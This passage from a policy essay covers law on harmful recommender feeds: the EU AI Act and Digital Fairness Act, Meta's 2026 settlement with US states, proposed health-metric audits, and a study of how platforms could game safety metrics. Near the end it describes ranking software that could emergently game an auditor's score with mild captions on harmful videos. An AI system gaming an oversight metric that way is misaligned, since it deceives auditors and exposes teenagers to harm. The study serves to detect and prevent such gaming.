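- as a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Lawyers interested in emergent harm pay attention to this ban because the second condition, "the objective, or the effect", means that nobody has to prove what the system was for. The Commission reads "purposefully" in the first condition loosely, although the word seems to require intent. Under its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a provider need not intend to cause harm, and the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques during training without anyone wanting it to. The simulated recommender that learned to polarise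 its users would be an example.

Recommenders fall within the AI Act's definition of AI, which lists recommendations among a system's outputs, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an ordinary feed. The guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they rest on transparent methods and users' own preferences and controls. The third condition is also an obstacle because it requires comparing what the person decided with what they would have decided otherwise. The YouTube research shows that this comparison is hard even for a team with hundreds of automated accounts. The harm must also be significant, which would exclude one more hour of scrolling but might include months of lost sleep.

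A neighbouring ban in the AI Act may suit feeds for teenagers better. It forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it applies when the objective or the effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that is likely to do significant harm, but it omits the word "purposefully". The penalties for breaking either ban are higher than under the DSA, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For most feeds the DSA remains the more practical law, because it applies to a risk before anyone has shown what a particular person would have done without the recommender.

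### The Digital Fairness Act

Amnesty International has documented how TikTok's feed could draw children towards depressive and suicidal videos. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Amnesty's Lisa Dittmer (2026) argues that many platforms share this design and that only binding general rules will change it, rather than fixes to one platform at a time. The Commission already published guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA in July 2025. They describe measures that platforms may take, including changes to recommenders that reduce exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

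The Commission proposed two laws that go further, the KIDS Act on children's online safety in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and apply to every trader with an online interface, not just the largest platforms. It would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", a test that again depends on the design and not on the designer's aims. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the act would count continuing to use a service as a commercial decision by the consumer. A feed whose design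 keeps people scrolling against their better judgement would then distort a decision that consumer law protects, even if nobody has bought anything.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users would also be able to disable features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. This wording covers intended and foreseeable harm, so it would reach an emergent effect only once the company should have foreseen it. Platforms could hardly claim that compulsive scrolling was unforeseeable after the American verdicts and the TikTok findings.

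The proposal is still far from being law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply twelve months after they entered into force, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new prohibitions but objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. For example, the off switch would help someone who has already decided to spend less time on an app, but a person with a compulsive habit is the least likely to look for a setting. Making "off" the default would protect that person too, and others could still turn the feature on.

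## The Meta settlement and proposals to limit measured harm

Meta reached a settlement with most American states on 26 August 2026. Several of its protections apply to teenagers by default, unlike the off switch in the EU's proposal, and only a parent can lift the main ones. The states had sued in 2023, accusing Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use and of misleading families about the risks. Meta denied the allegations. A trial of claims by four of the states had been under way in Oakland, California, for just over a week when the two sides settled. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the final judgment the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

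The widely reported figure of $17.1 billion is a maximum. Meta guarantees about $12 billion, and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta will pay over ten years, so the guaranteed part is about $1.2 billion a year, or 2 per cent of its 2025 profit. California is guaranteed about $154 million a year, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Suits by individuals and school districts continue.

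### Rules that are easy to check

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Nearly all are conduct rules.

| Term for users under 18 | If the rivals join | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day by default; only a parent can lift the limit | One hour | Conduct |
| No use from midnight to 6 a.m. by default; only a parent can lift the block | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Conduct |
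| No notifications at night or in school hours by default | No change | Conduct |
| The option of a feed that is not personalised | No change | Conduct |
| No like counts and no cosmetic surgery filters | No change | Conduct |
| A response to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | No change | Metric |

Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a required level of accuracy. This is a second rule based on a metric. Scientific American reports that teenagers will also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

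A state official can check the night block by opening a teenager's account at one in the morning. If the app is blocked, Meta has complied, even if the teenager is still awake on TikTok. The metric rules have a similar limitation, because they measure how fast Meta replies and how well it estimates ages. A prompt automated refusal might satisfy the rule on reply speed, depending on what counts as a response.

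The default limit of two hours a day comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, less than the 90 hours the New Mexico order allows, but a parent can lift it. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too heavily on parents and does too little about default algorithms. Infinite scroll stays, and teenagers get the non-personalised feed only if they choose it. Some terms change little, since Meta says it will keep its current content standards for teenagers and its current default of private accounts.

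The settlement's clauses about rivals address Judge Biedscheid's worry that restricting Meta alone would send teenagers to its competitors. Meta's limits tighten if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent duties through settlements, legislation or verified voluntary compliance. A new app could undo this condition if it had at least five million teenage users and they spent 30 minutes a day on it over four months. Within hours of settling, Meta published a letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures. If they and Snap did, Meta would owe about $5 billion more but lose fewer teenagers to them.

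### An auditor without a target

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the settlement, and that New Mexico could not get oversight this strong into its own court order. The auditor may question Meta's staff and examine its systems, raw data and internal communications as needed to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms. It can take concerns directly to the committee. If it finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations do not bind the company.

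This access is much wider than Guidehouse had in practice when it checked Meta's Variance Reduction System for housing ads, but Guidehouse had a number to check. The Meta judgment commits the company to measuring and reducing teenagers' harmful experiences, using metrics that the auditor approves, but appears to set no figure for the reduction. If the share of teenagers reporting such experiences fell from 20 per cent to 19.9, the auditor could confirm both percentages but would have no standard for judging whether the improvement was too small. The auditor's main task is to check whether Meta has implemented the measures it promised, and Meta could implement all of them without making anyone safer.

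Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who also testified in New Mexico, wants "effectiveness obligations", with someone other than Meta measuring the harm. Jeff Allen, of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, points out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. Outside researchers, who might notice if a metric had improved for the wrong reasons, would not see it either.

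### Acute and structural harm

Three years earlier, *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) had proposed obligations of the kind Béjar wants. The paper distinguishes acute harm from structural harm. An *acute* harm is damage that one person or system does to another by a discrete act over a short time, such as a threat. A *structural* harm builds up through repeated exposure and appears as damage to a population, meaning a group of people in similar circumstances whom a platform influences in similar ways.

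Content moderation suits acute harms, because a reviewer can find a threat and delete it. It is much less effective against structural harms. A girl who sees three hundred pictures of very thin models in a month may come to dislike her body, though a reviewer would rightly approve each picture. Whether a harm is acute or structural depends on how it can be found, not on who is at fault, so a structural harm can be intended, foreseen or emergent.

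Lubin and Gilbert take public health as their model. Nineteenth-century industrial growth made people ill, and governments responded by developing ways to measure and combat disease. Lubin and Gilbert conclude that regulators first need to be able to observe that a cause has an effect, even before they can explain it. The physician John Snow did this when he traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854, about thirty years before Robert Koch isolated the bacterium. For platforms, the equivalent of counting cases would be to measure users' health in the randomised tests that companies already use to measure growth.

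The central rule is a form of outcome-based accountability that uses health metrics to limit optimisation. A company may pursue profit or any other goal up to the point where its product meaningfully damages a population's health. Product teams would keep their growth targets but would also have to meet a "do no harm" standard on chosen health measures.

These proposals depend on choosing the right measures. Lubin and Gilbert suggest starting with mental health and trust in society, because they expect wide agreement that harm to either is important. That seems right for mental health, which doctors can measure with tested questionnaires. The comparison with cholera fits trust poorly, because everyone in 1854 wanted fewer cholera deaths, but a fall in trust may be a healthy response to a corrupt government. A rule that penalised such a fall would discourage a platform from spreading accurate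 news of the corruption.

### A plan for a court

Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, turned the idea into a programme that a judge could order or a company could accept in a settlement. Three of the ten co-authors, including Lubin and Zachary Ward, whose estimates New Mexico used at its trial, disclose that an attorney general had retained them as experts in social media litigation. Lubin, Liu and colleagues note that companies can agree to terms that a legislature might be unable to impose. Tobacco manufacturers, for example, accepted marketing limits similar to some that courts had struck down in state laws. This may explain how the states obtained an independent auditor and a choice of feed from Meta three weeks after Biedscheid had refused New Mexico a monitor and any change to the algorithms.

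Half of the programme would take place inside the company. The company would keep a *universal holdout*, a group of users who receive no product updates for six or twelve months, except those it would be unethical to withhold. Court-appointed researchers would see a list of the company's experiments with their results, and the goals it uses to judge its product teams. Relevant tests would have to include measures of harm, such as users' bad experiences or lost sleep. The researchers would check individual records only to audit the results, and would publish totals.

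The other half does not need the company's cooperation. Independent researchers would repeatedly survey users of several platforms over several years, asking some of the same questions as the company. They could then check whether the company's figures matched their own, and whether its users fared worse than those of its competitors. Both halves would include separate results for groups at special risk, including the 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent of users who spend the most time on the platform.

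The same platform can look safe or dangerous depending on what is measured. Lubin and colleagues cite a Facebook report that only 0.08 per cent of views were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment, while surveys found that 11 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had been bullied within seven days. Both figures can be true, though Lubin and colleagues treat them as a mismatch. At a rate of 0.08 per cent, a teenager who views 1,400 posts a week will see, on average, about one that breaks the rules. A parent wants to know how many teenagers are bullied, which the surveys measure, rather than what share of views are of content that breaks the rules. An auditor with the power to approve Meta's metrics could insist on measures like those in the surveys.

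The programme sets no limit on harm, and Lubin and colleagues leave the court to decide how much is too much. They argue that openness about tests and goals would by itself create some accountability, which is plausible where the public can see the results. Like an ordinary A/B test, the holdout would be far better at detecting a feature that keeps teenagers awake than one that coarsens politics for everybody.

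### How a limit would decide a launch

A hypothetical video app has five million teenage users. Its engineers want the next video to start before the current one ends. They test this as version A, alongside a version B that is the same except that it turns the feature off after 10 p.m. In each group, 100,000 teenagers answer a survey. The figures are invented, but the ranges are calculated from them using the usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval.

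| | Current app | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| Lost sleep to the app at least twice in the past week | 12.0% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| Range for the increase, in percentage points | | 0.3 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.4 |

A company that considers only time spent will launch version A and gain three minutes a day, but about 30,000 more teenagers will regularly lose sleep. If a settlement forbids any launch unless the test rules out an increase in lost sleep of more than half a percentage point, the company cannot launch A, because its range extends to 0.9 points. The range for B stops at 0.4, so the company can launch B and keep three-fifths of the extra time.

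The burden of proof affects how large a survey the company has reason to run. If only 20,000 teenagers in each group had answered, the range for A would run from slightly below zero to 1.2. A rule that blocks launches *shown* to cause harm would then allow A, which would give the company a reason to keep its surveys small. If the company instead had to rule out excessive harm, both versions would fail, and it would have a reason to run a bigger survey.

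Even a well-written limit on single launches can be too weak. Thirty changes as mild as B would each pass but together raise the share of teenagers losing sleep from 12 to 15 per cent, so the settlement would also need a limit on the gap between the current app and the holdout. Averages can also hide harm concentrated in a small group. B's estimated increase of 0.1 points amounts to 5,000 teenagers, and if all of them were among the 50,000 heaviest users, the rate in that group would have risen by ten points. This is why the reporting on small groups in Lubin and colleagues' plan matters.

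### Restricting what a feed may optimise

A regulator could restrict the ranking formula or its data instead of measuring harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, where two of Lubin's co-authors work, proposed one such approach in 2025. Its *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms rank for *long-term user value*, meaning outcomes users would endorse on reflection, and make this the default for minors. Platforms would also publish the data and weights their rankings use, and run long holdout experiments with audited results.

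Long-term value is a better goal than clicks, but a platform still has to measure it. If the platform counts how often people come back, it is still optimising engagement, only over a longer period, and in simulations that goal rewarded recommenders for changing the people who used them. Questionnaires are safer if the company does not choose the questions alone. Publishing the weights, as recommended, would help outsiders sooner, because they could at least see what a platform had decided to reward.

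New York and California have chosen a simpler restriction. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed mainly as one that uses data about the user to select or rank posts. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025. California's SB 976, also passed in 2024, contains a similar ban. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025 but blocked a requirement to hide like counts, and Meta then brought its own challenge. As passed, the California law covers only users a platform actually knows are minors until January 2027, when platforms must begin making a reasonable effort to determine whether users are minors.

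These are conduct rules about data, and both go further than the Meta settlement, which keeps the personalised feed as the default. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says more needs to be done about the data practices behind the harm, and these laws would meet part of that complaint. But they do not forbid ranking by engagement. A platform could show every teenager the posts that drew the most comments nationwide, and that feed might contain as much quarrelling as a personalised one. It would probably hold each teenager's attention less well, and it could not give a sad teenager an endless supply of sad videos.

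### A better score with the same harm

Goodhart's law applies to a regulator's proxies as much as to a platform's. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommenders. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) examine how a company could satisfy such a metric without reducing the amount of harmful material people see.

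In their model, an auditor publishes a method for scoring content from 0 to 1 and a limit on the average score of everything a platform recommends. The platform chooses whichever mix of items is worth most to it within that limit. Many items exist in several versions, such as a video with two captions. The auditor groups versions with the same meaning into a class. If the scoring software rates two versions of the same harmful video differently, the platform can lower its average by switching to the lower-scoring one.

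Three items from Burnat and Davidson's test catalogue are enough to show the effect. The descriptions are invented, and the numbers are theirs.

| Item | Value to the platform | Direct score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cooking video | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Video promoting starvation, plain caption | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same video, caption about "my week of meals" | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

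With a limit of 0.15 and direct scoring, the platform can fill its entire feed with the starvation video under its mild caption and still pass the audit, even though every recommendation is harmful.

The proposed safeguard, called a *semantic envelope*, gives each version the highest score that any version in its class receives, so a mild caption no longer lowers the harmful video's score. If that video takes up a share *y* of the feed, the average score is 0.95*y* + 0.14(1 − *y*), which stays within 0.15 only if *y* is at most about 1.2 per cent. Burnat and Davidson prove that this is the smallest change to the scores that treats all versions in a class alike and never lowers a score. Giving each version the average score for its class would also stop the switching, but it would understate the danger of a class in which the auditor had already found a high-risk version.

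The repaired score also gives a guarantee:

share of harmful content ≤ (average repaired score ÷ α) + η

Here α is the lowest repaired score of any class labelled harmful, and η is an upper bound on the share of the feed that the auditor has mislabelled. In the full catalogue α is 0.85. With a limit of 0.20 and no labelling errors, at most 23.5 per cent of the feed can be harmful. Under direct scoring the ceiling is 200 per cent, because one harmful version scores only 0.10. Since the guarantee holds whatever the platform does, the auditor doesn't need to know what the company wants.

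Labelling errors are the main weakness. If the auditor wrongly labels a single harmful video as safe, the platform could fill the whole feed with that video, so high average accuracy is little assurance. If the software scores every version of something harmful near zero, there is no high score for the repair to copy. Burnat and Davidson also leave out platforms that create new versions or bargain over the rules, and they test only invented catalogues. They show that a metric can be gamed this way, but not that any platform has done it.

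No employee would have to plan the deception, either. Engineers might give the ranking software the audit limit as a constraint, and optimisation would lead it to the mild captions, much as it led simulated recommenders to polarise users. The gaming would be emergent until someone at the company noticed that the score had improved while teenagers' complaints had not. Outsiders could detect the same discrepancy using independent surveys like those in Lubin and colleagues' plan, but only if they could also see the score.

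### Cheap alternatives and fault

Researchers have begun to measure how much engagement platforms would lose with a safer ranking, and they have done so without the platforms' permission. In the 2024 experiment on X with 1,256 volunteers, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feed. After ten days, people who had seen fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and they spent slightly less time on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley helped lead, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with more than 9,000 Americans around the 2024 election. According to its 2026 results, hostility between the parties fell by only about 0.03 standard deviations on average. Time spent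 fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

These experiments suggest that a platform can make its feed less hostile without losing much, though the benefits are also small. But like the 2020 Facebook experiments, they changed only volunteers' feeds, so they cannot show how writers would adapt. Politicians who get less attention for attacks might write fewer of them, which would increase the benefits, or they might post more elsewhere, which would increase the platform's losses.

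In a negligence case, a cheap alternative helps show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the video app earns one cent from each minute of a teenager's attention. Choosing B instead of A would reduce viewing by 1.2 minutes a day for each of five million users, which would cost the company about $22 million a year. It would also spare about 25,000 teenagers from regularly losing sleep, or one for every $876. A jury could well find it unreasonable to refuse that change, and because the company ran the test itself, it could not claim it didn't know about the harm or the alternative. If it had never tested B, the jury would have to decide whether a careful company would have done so.

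The low cost of a safer design is weaker evidence of intent. Money explains why a company would refuse a design that cost it a fifth of its revenue, but when the design costs almost nothing, as with Facebook's cut to the angry reaction's weight in ranking, ignorance or other priorities may explain a refusal better than greed. A company that knew the safer design was free and still kept the harmful one would need to give some other reason, and without one, a court might wonder whether the company wanted the harm.
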